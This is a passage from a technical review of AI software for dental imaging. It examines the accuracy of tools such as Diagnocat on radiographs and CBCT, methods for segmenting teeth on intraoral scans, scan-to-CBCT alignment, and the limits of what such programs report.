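Spongy inner bone weakens the beam only a little, so a lesion that stays inside it produces a small Δ. The dense outer plate weakens it much more, so the dark area becomes obvious once the lesion erodes the plate. Before that, ordinary variation in the plate, neighbouring roots or sinus wall can exceed Δ.

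*Deep Learning-Based Periapical Lesion Detection on Panoramic Radiographs* (Szabó, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) describes Diagnocat's two-stage system for panoramic radiographs. One network finds, outlines and numbers the teeth, and the program crops the image around them. A second network, trained on 5,000 panoramic radiographs, draws boxes around suspicious areas, adjusts their edges over several rounds and averages the scores. The dentist sees a green box with a label such as "periapical radiolucency" (a dark area at the root tip).

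Some programs mark a lesion with a box, which shows its position but not its shape, and on a flat image one box can cover several roots. Other programs outline the lesion. Both kinds mark the lesion's two-dimensional shadow, which doesn't show its depth or volume.

### Periapical radiographs checked against CBCT

In *The detection of apical radiolucencies in periapical radiographs*, Allihaibi, Koller and Mannocci tested Diagnocat on 339 teeth, nearly all molars, that were about to have their first root canal treatment at a London hospital. The patients had CBCT scans because they had joined clinical trials, not because a dentist thought their case looked suspicious, so the sample is less skewed towards difficult cases than those in most comparisons with CBCT.

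Two endodontists set the reference standard from the scans, and two others read the radiographs without clinical information. They counted a dark area as a lesion if it was at least twice as wide as the normal ligament space. CBCT showed lesions in 121 teeth. The table's counts for the 30% threshold are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Endodontists | Diagnocat, 50% threshold | Diagnocat, 30% threshold |
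|---|---|---|---|
| Lesions found, of 121 | 79 | 58 | 85 |
| Healthy teeth flagged, of 218 | 5 | 10 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 65.3% | 47.9% | 70.3% |
| Specificity | 97.7% | 95.4% | 78.0% |

The software would have added almost nothing as a second reader. The endodontists missed 42 lesions, and the software found only one of them at the default 50% threshold. It also flagged ten teeth that the endodontists had correctly judged healthy. Less experienced dentists might benefit more.

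Of the 271 teeth that the software did not flag, 63 (23%) had a lesion on CBCT. These counts do not support the investigators' suggestion that the software could help to rule out disease, which they based on its specificity being close to that of the endodontists.

Detection depended heavily on the tooth. The software found 30 of 45 lesions on lower first molars but only 4 of 19 on lower second molars, where the overlying bone is denser. The endodontists found only 7 of those 19. On upper first molars, whose spreading roots overlap each other and the sinus, the software found 14 of 35 lesions and the endodontists found 23.

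The pattern reversed in the same group's second study, which covered 376 teeth at follow-up after root canal treatment. Aloufi reports that Diagnocat found 67.3% of the lesions and the endodontists found 49.3%, but Diagnocat's specificity was lower, at 82.3% against 92.5%. Overall accuracy per tooth was similar, according to ADA Morning Huddle's *AI vs. clinician assessment of endodontic treatment outcomes*. One proposed explanation is that the bright filling material makes lesions easier for the software to detect. The network may also have learned that root-filled teeth often have lesions, which would raise its scores for both diseased and healthy root-filled teeth.

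Albochi, Kamel and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence in detecting periapical lesions*, compared CBCT, radiographs and the AI software Diagnocat in 177 teeth at a dental hospital in Egypt. The software read only the CBCT scans. It found 85 of 101 lesions (84.2%) and wrongly flagged five of 76 healthy teeth. A researcher who read only the radiographs found 65 lesions (64.4%) and flagged no healthy teeth. The software had the better images, so its higher detection rate doesn't show that it reads images better than a person.

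The same study shows how a weak reference standard can make correct findings look like errors. The software's specificity fell from 93.4% to 71.4% when Albochi and colleagues scored its output against radiograph readings, because 32 of the teeth it flagged looked healthy on the radiograph. The published counts imply that 27 of these 32 had a lesion on CBCT.

In both the London and Egyptian studies, people reading radiographs of untreated or mostly untreated teeth missed about a third of the lesions that CBCT showed. The true share of missed disease is probably larger, since CBCT also misses some. Allihaibi, Koller and Mannocci cite a cadaver study in which, judged against microscopic examination, CBCT had a sensitivity of 89% and periapical radiographs 38%.

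### Scoring software against readers of the same image

Szabó and colleagues used a much easier test. They selected 308 teeth with a clearly visible lesion and 308 without one from 357 panoramic radiographs. Two radiologists set the reference standard from the same images. Diagnocat found 240 of the lesions, a sensitivity of 78%, and flagged none of the healthy teeth, a specificity of 100%.

This design overstates the software's accuracy, because the sample leaves out both the lesions hidden by overlapping anatomy and the ambiguous shadows most likely to cause false positives.

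The count of 240 also includes 36 teeth that the software labelled "root fragment", a term it uses when decay has nearly destroyed the crown. Without them, sensitivity would be 66%. Only ten of the healthy teeth had root fillings, compared with 106 of the diseased ones. The software raised no false alarms on those ten, but with so few teeth the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as about 31%. Sensitivity for canines was 27%. Three of the paper's eight authors worked for the manufacturer.

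Using the endodontists' reading of the radiographs as the reference standard would have raised the software's sensitivity in the London data from 48% to 68%, with the same flags. The endodontists reported lesions on 84 of the radiographed teeth, and the software flagged 57 of these. An earlier test of Diagnocat on 60 teeth, also scored against readers of the radiographs, gave a sensitivity of 92.3%.

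On panoramic radiographs, sensitivity measured against CBCT is much lower than 78%. Kazimierczak and colleagues found a sensitivity of 33% for Diagnocat, and Aloufi cites a study in which experienced clinicians reached 34%. The low sensitivity is therefore mainly due to the limits of the image. Software can also do worse at a new site. In another study that Aloufi describes, a network's sensitivity on panoramic radiographs dropped from 48% to 22% on external data.

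*Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Dental Expertise in Diagnosing Periapical Pathosis* (2026) tested ChatGPT-5, a general-purpose chatbot that has since been superseded, on 256 periapical radiographs, half of which three radiologists had judged abnormal. The chatbot labelled 112 of the 128 abnormal images as abnormal, a sensitivity of 87.5%, but it also labelled 112 of the 128 normal images as abnormal. Its answers therefore gave no information about which patients had disease.

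### Decay between teeth

Bitewings are the standard image for decay between teeth because they show the touching surfaces with little overlap. *Evaluating AI diagnostic accuracy in approximal dental caries detection on bitewing radiographs* (Giannakopoulos, Kavadella and colleagues, 2026) tested Diagnocat on 100 bitewings from a dental clinic in Cyprus. Two experienced dental academics read the same images and agreed that 193 of the 1,540 tooth surfaces had decay.

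The software found 141 of the 193 decayed surfaces (73.1%) and left 94.3% of the sound surfaces unflagged. Of its 218 flags, 77 were false, or about three for every four bitewings. If only 5% of surfaces had decay, instead of 12.5% as in this sample, about 60% of flags would be false at the same error rates. The investigators excluded images with overlapping contacts or extensive metal restorations, so the results do not cover some of the hardest cases.

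Pooled estimates usually show higher sensitivity but somewhat lower specificity. *Examining the diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence for detecting dental caries*, a 2025 review of reviews, reports 85% sensitivity and 90% specificity. These figures combine several types of image, including panoramic radiographs, on which neighbouring teeth often overlap. The reviewers warn that this pooling makes the results harder to apply in practice.

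Early decay is far harder to find than these averages suggest. Gonzalez-Valenzuela, Mettes and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of deep learning-based AI models for early caries lesion detection*, radiographed extracted teeth from several angles, and an expert marked early decay on micro-CT scans of the same teeth. They trained seven networks, each on a different set of labels, and tested them on 370 images, ten per tooth. The results are imprecise because the test covered only 37 teeth.

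The most sensitive network learned from labels that three dentists had agreed on. It found 33% of the early decay visible on micro-CT and 44% of the decay the dentists had labelled. It correctly identified 44 areas in both comparisons, but micro-CT showed about 135 areas of decay across the test images, whereas the dentists had marked about 100. The dentists' omissions therefore made the network seem more sensitive. No network found more than 17% of the decay in the outer half of the enamel.

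Training on better labels, taken from micro-CT, did not clearly help. The network found only 29% of the early decay, probably because much of it leaves no usable trace in a radiograph. Dentists face the same limit, and *The ADEPT study* cites a review in which radiographs had an average sensitivity for decay between teeth of 24% in clinical studies and 43% in laboratory studies.

### Bone loss from gum disease

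To measure bone loss, a program typically locates the lower edge of the enamel, the edge of the bone and the root tip. It can then calculate

Bone loss (%) = 100 × (distance from enamel edge to bone edge) / (distance from enamel edge to root tip)

The ratio largely cancels out magnification, but a small error in locating the enamel edge affects both distances. Healthy bone also starts slightly below the enamel, so the program needs a cut-off above zero.

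Khubrani, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Detection of periodontal bone loss and periodontitis from 2D dental radiographs*, reviewed 30 studies and pooled ten of them, finding a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 76%. None of the 30 studies reached the highest quality category, according to *Diagnostic and Therapeutic Approaches in Periodontology*. Reported accuracy also varies widely. *Fractal Analysis and Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Detection of Periodontal Bone Loss*, a 2026 review, lists sensitivities from 23% to 100% and specificities from 41% to 99%.

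Commercial software can agree well with radiologists. *Assessment of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Software* reports 91.1% sensitivity and 93.1% specificity for bone loss on periapical radiographs, measured against radiologists' readings. However, accuracy depends on the shape of the loss. *The Application and Performance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* describes a program for panoramic radiographs that found all cases of overall bone loss but did worst on vertical defects, which are narrow pits beside a single root. Remaining bone in front of or behind the pit can hide it.

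Even a perfect radiographic measurement would not be enough to diagnose gum disease on its own. *From Panoramic Radiographs to AI-Assisted Radiographic Periodontal Charting* still treats the dentist's charting of the gums as the gold standard. A radiograph shows bone loss, which may have happened years ago, but not whether the gums are inflamed now.

### One product on three types of image

The October 2026 pilot by Czyż and colleagues, which scored Diagnocat against a single expert, also included 15 radiographs taken inside the mouth and 15 panoramic radiographs. The table compares these results with those for CBCT. Each cell gives sensitivity, then positive predictive value.

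| Finding | Inside the mouth | Panoramic | CBCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease at the root tip | 80% / 67% | 67% / 67% | 84% / 53% |
| Decay and other crown defects | 70% / 64% | 59% / 52% | 100% / 34% |
| Missing teeth | 100% / 75% | 94% / 88% | 69% / 94% |

The table does not show which type of image is best for the software, because the three groups contained different patients with different diseases and the investigators picked the images by convenience. They gave no confidence intervals because 15 patients per group are too few for a useful estimate.

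The expert read the same image as the software and, on a panoramic radiograph, could mark only visible lesions. The 67% sensitivity for disease at the root tip was therefore calculated without lesions hidden on the radiograph. This may be why the gap between panoramic radiographs and CBCT is much smaller here than in studies that use CBCT as the reference for both.

Specificity is even less certain. For the images taken inside the mouth, it was 59%, based on only 27 healthy locations, of which the software flagged 11. The expert's charting determined which healthy locations counted, so a complete tooth-by-tooth chart could have given a different figure. Easy findings also raised some of the averages. On panoramic radiographs, sensitivity was 73% across all findings but 66% when missing teeth were left out of the calculation.

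### Shadows that look like disease

On a panoramic radiograph, air between the tongue and the palate can leave a dark band across the upper root tips. Szabó and colleagues found that this air did not affect how well software detected real lesions. The software found 50 of 69 lesions (72%) with the air space and 32 of 44 (73%) without it. The comparison covered only diseased teeth, so it does not measure how often air causes false alarms. Normal openings can also look like lesions, and Albochi and colleagues mention the sinus and the mental foramen, the hole near the lower premolars where a nerve leaves the jaw.

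On bitewings, the enamel of neighboring teeth overlaps if the beam does not pass straight through the gap between them. The overlap appears as a bright patch that can hide decay. Near the gum line, the beam crosses less tooth material at the curved edge of the root. This produces a dark area called cervical burnout, which can be mistaken for decay.

A dark band beside a filling on a radiograph is often an illusion. Where a bright area meets a darker one, the eye exaggerates the contrast and sees an extra dark line, known as a Mach band. *The Diagnostic Relevance and Interfaces Covered by Mach Band Effect in Dentistry* found 77 publications that mention the effect, but few had investigated it. Covering the bright area can help distinguish the illusion from decay, because a Mach band then disappears while decay remains visible. A neural network processes pixel values, so it isn't subject to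 this illusion, but it could learn the same mistake if dentists labelled these bands as decay in its training data. Cervical burnout, by contrast, is present in the pixel values.

Harmless triangular shadows are also common on upper molars. *Radiographic artifacts in the diagnosis of dental caries* (Dioguardi, Guerra and colleagues, 2025) found them on 26% of 1,021 teeth in two studies. In three other studies, people mistook such shadows or Mach bands for decay or fractures in about 13% of readings. The evidence is weak and concerns human readers, so software could make this mistake more or less often.

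A correct flag for early decay can still lead to unnecessary drilling. Dentists usually treat decay confined to the enamel with fluoride, advice on cleaning and diet, or sometimes a resin that seals the damaged area. Drilling normally becomes an option once decay reaches the dentine, the softer layer beneath, according to *Artificial intelligence-assisted training for proximal caries diagnosis by undergraduate dental students*. At that depth the surface has probably broken down, but a bitewing cannot confirm this or show whether the decay is still active.

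## Analysing intraoral scans

An intraoral scan records only surfaces, so a program has to separate teeth from gum by shape, mainly by the crease where they meet. Doing this by hand takes 45 to 60 minutes per scan, according to *Evaluating the Suitability of Different Intraoral Scan Resolutions* (Weekley, Duckworth and colleagues, 2025), while software takes seconds. Aligner plans and crown designs both depend on this separation.

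### From mesh to labelled teeth

A typical scan has more than 200,000 triangles, too many for most networks to process at once. Of the 12 earlier studies that Weekley and colleagues list, 11 reduced the scan to between 10,000 and 16,000 triangles or points. The usual method, quadric decimation, removes edges one at a time, always choosing the edge whose removal changes the shape least, so flat areas lose more triangles than sharp folds.

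The program then describes each remaining triangle with a list of numbers. Weekley and colleagues used 24 numbers, which give the coordinates of the three corners and the centre, and the direction the surface faces at each of these four points. *Robust Segmentation of Partial and Imperfect Dental Arches* (Alsheghri, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) left out the corners and added curvature, which changes abruptly at the edge of a tooth.

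From these numbers, the network computes a probability p(i,c) that triangle i belongs to class c. There are usually 17 classes, one for each of the 16 tooth positions in a jaw and one for gum. The most probable labels often have ragged edges and stray patches, and many programs clean them up with a graph cut. This algorithm looks for the set of labels with the lowest total cost:

Cost = −Σᵢ log p(i,cᵢ) + λ · Σ w(i,j)

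Here cᵢ is the label of triangle i, and the second sum covers only pairs of neighbouring triangles with different labels. The first term penalises labels to which the network gave a low probability, and the second penalises long boundaries. The weight w(i,j) is small where the surface folds sharply, which draws the boundary towards the crease, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

Next, each triangle of the full mesh takes the label of the nearest triangle in the reduced mesh. Some programs then refine the boundary on the full mesh with another graph cut or a second network.

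### Points, graphs, voxels and pictures

A U-Net needs a regular grid of voxels or pixels, but the triangles of a mesh vary in size and arrangement. Developers have dealt with this in four main ways, and *3DTeethSeg'22* (Ben-Hamadou, Smaoui and colleagues, 2023) describes examples of each.

Point methods treat the mesh as a cloud of separate points. One of them, ToothGroupNetwork, predicts the distance and direction from each point to the centre of its tooth. It then moves each point by that distance in that direction, which gathers the points into clusters, and treats each cluster as one tooth. It gives each tooth the number predicted most often among its points.

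Graph methods also use the connections between neighbouring triangles. One of them, TSGCNet, processes positions and surface directions separately before combining them, because positions show the coarse layout of the teeth and directions show the fine structure.

Voxel methods convert the mesh into a block of filled and empty cubes and run a three-dimensional U-Net on it. The cubes are coarser than the mesh, so the boundaries come out blurred and need a separate sharpening step.

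Projection methods take pictures of the mesh from several directions, label the pixels with an ordinary image network and transfer the labels back to the surface. If a spot gets different labels in different pictures, *3DTeethSAM* (2025) uses the most common one. Projection doesn't require a reduced mesh, but the pictures can't show the inside of narrow gaps between teeth.

Kubík and Španěl (2024), in *LMVSegRNN and Poseidon3D*, compared several of these approaches on difficult orthodontic scans. Their own projection method, which takes 49 pictures of each tooth, had an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.971 and a 95th-percentile boundary distance of 0.49 mm. A point network had 0.935 and 1.02 mm, and a network that processes mesh edges had 0.918 and 0.86 mm. But the competing networks worked on reduced meshes, so their worse results may be due more to lost detail than to the type of network.

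### What a reduced mesh costs at the gum line

The scanners used for the 3DTeethSeg collection record 30 to 80 points per square millimetre, so neighbouring points are about 0.11 to 0.18 mm apart. Reducing 200,000 triangles to 10,000 keeps one in 20, which increases the average spacing by a factor of √20, or about 4.5, to 0.5–0.8 mm. For comparison, gaps of more than 0.12 mm under a crown may cause lesions.

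This loss barely changes measures of whole-tooth overlap. Zhang, Wang and Lin (2026), in *FrameSeg3D*, therefore also report boundary IoU, which compares only the strips within 0.25 mm of each outline. They ran ToothGroupNetwork with and without its second step, which samples extra points near the boundaries. Without the extra points, whole-tooth IoU fell from 96.0% to 93.0%, but boundary IoU fell from 69.6% to 50.6%. The share of correctly numbered teeth stayed at 98.7%, because even a coarse mesh shows which tooth is which.

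Weekley and colleagues trained the same point network on meshes of six sizes. When they scored the network on the reduced meshes, its Dice score rose slightly as the mesh got coarser, from 0.932 at 16,000 triangles to 0.951 at 4,000. When they transferred the labels from the 4,000-triangle mesh to one with 16,000, the score dropped to 0.669. For the 6,000-triangle mesh, it dropped from 0.938 to 0.892. A high score on a reduced mesh is therefore weak evidence of a good outline on the original.

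The exact size of the drop is uncertain. The paper reports an overall accuracy of about 25% for the transferred labels, which is inconsistent with Dice scores of up to 0.91, so at least one set of figures is probably wrong. The investigators also never scored the network on the full mesh.

Projecting a tooth from above captures the gum line poorly, because the line runs along the side walls of the crown. When Zhang and colleagues used a single picture of each tooth from above instead of 12 from different angles, boundary IoU fell from 70.5% to 39.7%.

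### The 3DTeethSeg challenge and later results

The 3DTeethSeg challenge of 2022 provided the first large public collection of labelled scans, 1,800 in total from 900 patients, mainly at clinics in France and Belgium. Half the patients needed orthodontic treatment and half needed crowns or other replacements. About 70% were under 16. Annotators flattened each tooth into a two-dimensional map, drew its outline by hand, and sent the result to experienced clinicians, who returned it for correction if necessary. The organisers withheld 600 scans, containing 7,995 teeth, for testing.

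*TCATSeg* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the scores of the six teams in the final ranking. ToothGroupNetwork won with an average F1 score of 98.6% for its outlines, but it located and correctly numbered only 91.0% of the teeth. It missed or misnumbered about 720 teeth, or 1.2 per scan. The best team at numbering reached 92.9%, and He and colleagues' own program later reached 95.5% on the same test.

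In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a comparison of newer programs on the 600 test scans. The developers or the investigators had trained them all on scans from the same 420 patients, none of whom were in the test. "Whole-jaw pictures" is a version of FrameSeg3D that makes images of the entire jaw instead of one tooth at a time.

| Program | Whole-tooth IoU | Boundary IoU | Correctly numbered |
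|---|---|---|---|
| ToothGroupNetwork | 92.6% | 66.4% | 93.1% |
| TeethSplineSeg | 92.3% | 59.6% | 90.7% |
| 3DTeethSAM | 88.0% | 52.8% | 88.8% |
| ToothInstanceNet | 96.2% | 69.0% | 95.4% |
| Whole-jaw pictures | 90.3% | 57.8% | 91.8% |
| FrameSeg3D | 95.8% | 71.6% | 94.1% |

The two top-ranked programs examine each tooth separately after finding it. This slows FrameSeg3D, which needs about 22 seconds per jaw, while the others take between 2 and 9 seconds.

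Boundary scores from different papers are not comparable. *B-Spline Embedded Structure Learning for 3D Tooth Segmentation* (2026) defines the boundary by each point's ten nearest neighbours instead of a distance in millimetres. On another set of test scans, TeethSplineSeg scored 60.3% by Zhang and colleagues' measure and 70.9% by its developers' measure.

A 94% rate for numbering means about 0.8 wrong numbers per scan on average. These errors probably cluster, because one mistake can shift the numbers of a whole row of teeth. Many scans would then have no errors and a few would have several.

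Results vary more on scans from other sources. Son and colleagues trained a network on paired CBCT and intraoral scans, and report Dice scores of 93.2% on the 3DTeethSeg collection and 93.6% on an outside collection. ToothGroupNetwork reached only 86.9% on the outside collection.

### Partial scans

For a single crown, a dentist often scans only the tooth and a few neighbours. At the Montreal dental laboratory that supplied Alsheghri and colleagues' data, fewer than one scan in five covered a full arch. But developers have mostly worked with full-arch scans. *Two-Stage Mesh Deep Learning for Automated Tooth Segmentation and Landmark Localization* (2021), an early example, used 136 upper scans, nearly all with the same 14 teeth.

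In *A Critical Analysis of the Limitation of Deep Learning*, Jana, Maiti and Metaxas (2023) trained ten networks on full lower arches and then tested them on scans cut into pieces. The table gives the Dice scores for three of the networks.

| Part of the jaw | PointMLP | PointNet | MeshSegNet with graph cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole jaw | 0.911 | 0.894 | 0.878 |
| About ten teeth | 0.884 | 0.497 | 0.847 |
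| Half the jaw | 0.770 | 0.221 | 0.670 |
| About four teeth | 0.431 | 0.248 | 0.572 |
| About three teeth | 0.307 | 0.240 | 0.497 |

This probably happens because the networks rely on position. In a full arch, a triangle far back on one side is almost certainly part of a molar. After the program centres a scan of three molars, the same triangle may lie in a position that the network associates with a front tooth.

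Alsheghri and colleagues addressed this by moving every partial scan to its proper place in a standard arch before labelling it. The user enters the numbers of the first and last teeth, and a separate model of the tooth prepared for the crown helps distinguish the cheek side from the tongue side. They also cut full arches into pieces to create more training examples. On 60 partial scans, the average Dice score was 0.936 for lower jaws and 0.948 for upper jaws. Without the separate tooth model, both scores fell to about 0.89.

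As in ToothFairy2, tooth positions absent from both the scan and the output score 1, which inflates these averages. In a scan with four teeth, 12 of the 17 classes are absent, so a program that labelled everything as gum would still score at least 12/17, or 0.71. In a scan with six teeth, an average of 0.936 corresponds to only about 0.84 for the gum and the teeth present.

The crown-design pipeline in *From Full and Partial Intraoral Scans to Crown Proposal* was more accurate near the prepared tooth than elsewhere. In 41 test cases, the median Dice score was above 0.95 for the prepared tooth and its two neighbours, and the pipeline's estimates of these teeth's centres were typically off by less than 0.25 mm. An accurate centre doesn't guarantee an accurate margin, because errors on opposite sides of a tooth can cancel out.

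### Crowded, missing and unusual teeth

He and colleagues tested seven networks, without retraining them, on 400 scans of more difficult cases from an orthodontic hospital, with severe crowding, missing teeth and irregular arches. The best network's Dice score fell from 93.9% to 82.3%, and the share of teeth it identified correctly fell from 96.5% to 90.0%. The worst network, TSGCNet, dropped from 89.6% to 60.3%. Some of this loss may be because the scans came from a new hospital and different annotators labelled them.

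Training on difficult cases seems to help. Kubík and Španěl trained their network on orthodontic scans with crowding, gaps, damaged teeth and partly erupted teeth, and it did almost as well on complex cases (IoU 0.971) as on simple ones (0.976). However, their test set was small, and they don't report results by type of problem, so the figures don't show how the network handles partly erupted teeth or the remains of a broken tooth.

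Wisdom teeth are hard to segment because they are rare in the training data. According to *SOFTooth* (2025), they appear in only about 5% of 3DTeethSeg cases. FrameSeg3D's training scans contained 12 wisdom teeth, compared with 152 in the test scans. In one run, the program outlined 87 teeth very badly, with an IoU below 0.5. It had failed to locate 84 of these, including 41 wisdom teeth.

As in CBCT, teeth that have drifted into a gap are easy to misnumber. Alsheghri and colleagues found that their program could outline such teeth correctly but shift their numbers, especially when one of two similar premolars was missing. When FrameSeg3D misnumbered a tooth, it also usually gave it a neighbouring tooth's number (404 of 431 cases). Relu's *Clinical Evidence*, a manufacturer's page, summarises a study of commercial software in which the average IoU was 91% and jaws with missing teeth scored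 lowest.

The brackets and wires of braces hide the crown and create sharp edges where there is no tooth boundary. Kubík and Španěl name braces as a weakness of graph cuts, which stop at sharp changes in curvature, but give no separate error rate for them. The organisers of 3DTeethSeg left braces and damaged teeth for later editions, so a good score in the challenge is not evidence that a program can handle either.

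### Gum recession and errors from the scanner

Receding gums expose part of the root and open spaces between the teeth. Schlenz, Schubert and colleagues (2020) explain in *Digital versus Conventional Impression Taking Focusing on Interdental Areas* that these spaces and the overhanging tooth surfaces beside them are hard to capture. The software also has to find a gum line that has moved from its usual position.

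A laboratory study published in August 2026 examined both problems on a model of teeth with gum disease, using the Dexis IS 3800 W, Medit i700w, Primescan 2, Primescan AC and Trios 5 scanners. Orthotown's *Automated Tooth Segmentation Faltered Around Recession in Scanner Comparison* (2026) reports that all five captured the areas between the teeth better than a conventional silicone impression. The Primescan 2 reproduced more than 80% of these areas correctly, while the Trios 5 and the Dexis scanner scored up to 20 percentage points lower.

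The investigators then compared each raw scan with the model after automatic segmentation, which isolates the error that the software adds. This error was concentrated at teeth with pronounced recession. The difference was statistically significant for the Trios 5 (P = 0.027) and the Dexis scanner (P = 0.044), the two that had also captured the spaces poorly. This suggests that bad scans make segmentation worse, but the evidence is modest because the study used a single model and neither P value is below 0.01, the threshold after a simple correction for five scanners.

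Where the scanner has a clear view, its errors are usually much smaller than those of the segmentation software. *In vivo precision of conventional and digital methods* compared repeated impressions of a quarter of the mouth and found typical differences of 0.019 to 0.059 mm, depending on the method. Scanners with a high frame rate varied more at the gums, while single-picture scanners varied more on the teeth. The segmentation programs that Kubík and Španěl tested had boundary errors of 0.5 to 2.4 mm at the 95th percentile.

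Repeat scans can't reveal an error that is the same each time, such as a surface the scanner never captures. Joining pictures also adds error. If each join adds an independent error of typical size σ, the total after n joins is about σ√n, but if all the errors are in the same direction, it is nσ. A short scan therefore accumulates less error, but it is harder for the software to label.

Scanner noise can also shift the tooth boundaries that the software draws. When Kubík and Španěl randomly moved the points of their test meshes by up to 0.2 mm, the IoU of their program fell from 0.971 to 0.953 and the tooth outlines became more jagged. Better segmentation can't fix a missing surface or a film of saliva that the scanner has recorded as tooth, so the dentist has to dry the tooth and scan it again.

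### From a wrong label to an aligner or crown

Aligner software moves each separated tooth towards its target position and designs a tray for every step. If the boundary between two teeth is 0.3 mm too far to one side, one tooth becomes 0.3 mm too wide and the other 0.3 mm too narrow. The row still has the right total length, so the mistake is easy to overlook. But the plan could include filing enamel from the wrong tooth, or leave a gap or a collision when the teeth move.

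If a strip of gum at the gum line is labelled as tooth, it moves with the tooth, so the tray has a ridge or hollow where the real gum hasn't moved. Schlenz, Schmidt and colleagues (2019; *In vitro comparison of analog versus digital impressions*) stress that aligner treatment requires correctly captured areas between the teeth. The five-scanner study did not test how often errors of this kind lead to a badly fitting tray.

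Numbering a tooth wrongly can cause errors in both treatment plans and measurements. For example, if a patient has lost tooth 45 and tooth 46 has drifted forward to close the gap, the software may label tooth 46 as 45. An aligner plan that uses typical positions for each number will then place a molar where a premolar belongs. Measurements can also go wrong because planning programs track movement with landmarks, such as cusp tips, that differ from tooth to tooth. The follow-up 3DTeethLand challenge in 2024 tested programs for finding these landmarks and provided labelled landmarks for 200 scans, according to *Leveraging Point Transformers for Detecting Anatomical Landmarks in Digital Dentistry* (2025).

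In crown design, the same mistake could make the software propose a premolar crown for a molar. A technician would probably notice and could quickly correct the number. Alsheghri and colleagues consider a well-outlined tooth with the wrong number less harmful than a tooth split between two labels, which someone has to repair by hand. However, the less harmful error can have the lower Dice score. In their examples, a scan with shifted numbers scored 0.760 and one with a split tooth scored 0.827.

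An error at the crown margin is harder to spot, because a boundary from a reduced mesh can be smooth and still miss the true edge by several times the 0.12 mm limit. The technician or dentist therefore needs to check the margin on the full mesh.

### Aligning a scan with CBCT

A printed implant guide takes its shape from the intraoral scan and its drilling path from the CBCT volume. The software aligns the two using the tooth crowns, which appear in both.

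The user or the software first marks a few matching points for a rough fit. A standard algorithm called iterative closest point (ICP) then improves it. For each point aᵢ on the intraoral scan, it finds the nearest point bᵢ on the tooth surface from the CBCT. It calculates the rotation R and shift t that minimise the average squared distance

(1/n) · Σᵢ ‖R·aᵢ + t − bᵢ‖²

and applies them to the scan. Because the nearest points have now changed, it repeats both steps until the fit stops improving.

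The average distance remaining between the scan and the CBCT surface after alignment is a poor measure of accuracy, because ICP minimises that distance. If metal streaks have distorted the crowns in the CBCT, ICP can fit the scan closely to the wrong surface. If the scan covers only a few teeth, it can also tilt with little effect on the average distance.

A better test uses markers that are visible in both images but were not used for the alignment. The target registration error is the distance between a marker's two positions after alignment. Some markers should be near the planned implant, because a small rotation error moves points more the further they are from the teeth. An error of θ radians moves a point at distance d from the axis of rotation by about d·θ, so a 1° error shifts an implant tip 20 mm from the axis by about 0.35 mm.

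This error takes up part of the 2 mm safety margin above the nerve canal. It also shifts every implant in the same plan, since they all share one alignment. Tests that compare planned with final implant positions can't isolate it, because their results also include errors in printing and drilling. Son and colleagues' network learned a different kind of alignment, which matches the internal features that the network computes from CBCT and intraoral scans rather than positions in millimetres.

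### Decay, gum inflammation and wear

Cavities change the shape of a tooth, so software can look for them in an ordinary scan. *CariesBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 5,932 scans of 2,966 patients. A program separated out each tooth and produced pictures of it from several sides, and AI models that handle both images and text answered questions about the pictures. The reference labels came from dental surveys and examinations, which makes them more independent than labels drawn on the scans.

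The models did much better on whole arches than on individual teeth. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, since superseded, scored 76.9% at identifying sound teeth in an arch but 31.8% at assessing the surfaces of a single tooth. Liu and colleagues then trained a smaller model on their data, which raised its accuracy on questions about single teeth from 34.4% to 44.7%, slightly below the 45.9% of the best model not trained on those data.

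These percentages measure correct answers to questions of varying difficulty, so they can't be converted into sensitivity or specificity. They do show that the models were far from reliable at locating decay on a particular surface. A program built only for detecting decay might do better. The models also depended on earlier segmentation by 3DTeethSAM. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, a retrained version of that program numbered only 88.8% of teeth correctly.

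Some scanners also take near-infrared or fluorescence images. Near-infrared light passes through healthy enamel, but decay scatters it and appears as a bright patch in reflected light. For fluorescence images, the scanner shines violet or blue light on the tooth, and decayed areas glow less than healthy ones or in a different colour. Both methods can reveal changes beneath an intact surface, which a mesh cannot show. Stains and fillings can also alter the images, so the software needs testing against micro-CT or histology.

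Signs of gum inflammation include redness, swelling and bleeding. An STL mesh has no colour, so software needs the scanner's colour images to assess redness. Neither the mesh nor the images show whether the gum bleeds when a dentist probes it. Software can measure swelling by comparing two scans, but repeat scans with high-frame-rate scanners differ most at the gums.

Measuring tooth wear also requires two scans, taken months or years apart. The software aligns them, usually with ICP, and calculates the distance between the surfaces at each point. Repeating an impression alone can produce differences of 0.02 to 0.06 mm, so a smaller loss can't be distinguished from measurement error.

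The measured wear also depends on which surfaces the software uses to align the scans. If it uses only the chewing surfaces and these have all worn down by 0.1 mm, it will move one scan by 0.1 mm and report almost no wear. Aligning on surfaces that wear little, such as the cheek side of the teeth, avoids this, provided the teeth haven't moved relative to one another. If they have, the software must align each tooth separately, and any error in outlining a tooth can then affect the result.

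## Findings outside the software's list, and unfamiliar scanners and patients

A program's sensitivity for periapical lesions applies only to that finding, on scans like those in the test. It does not cover conditions the program has no category for, and it may not hold for a scanner or patient unlike those in the training data.

### Why an empty report does not mean a normal scan

A detection network with no output for tumours can only miss a tumour or give a higher score to a listed finding that looks similar. An empty report therefore means only that every listed score stayed below its threshold. Segmentation has the same limit, because softmax divides all of the probability among the listed classes. A network without a class for lesions has to label a lesion as bone, tooth or background.

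The Canadian user manual from Diagnocat (2025) lists the findings its software is designed to detect on CBCT. The list has dozens of dental entries, from pulp stones to missed canals, but only two non-dental ones, signs of abnormal bone structure and signs of an abnormal maxillary sinus. Neither names a disease. The jaw joints, neck arteries and nasal cavity are not on the list. The manual warns that the software isn't designed to detect anything else and tells clinicians to review the original images. A 2026 Diagnocat product page adds a colour map of the airway with its cross-sectional area, but this feature measures the airway and doesn't check it for disease.

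The manufacturer tested the two non-dental categories and reports a sensitivity of 94.6% on CBCT, with a confidence interval of 85.7% to 100%. The interval is wide, so the test probably included only a few dozen abnormal cases. The test also used images reformatted from the CBCT volume, so it doesn't show how well the software searches the whole scan.

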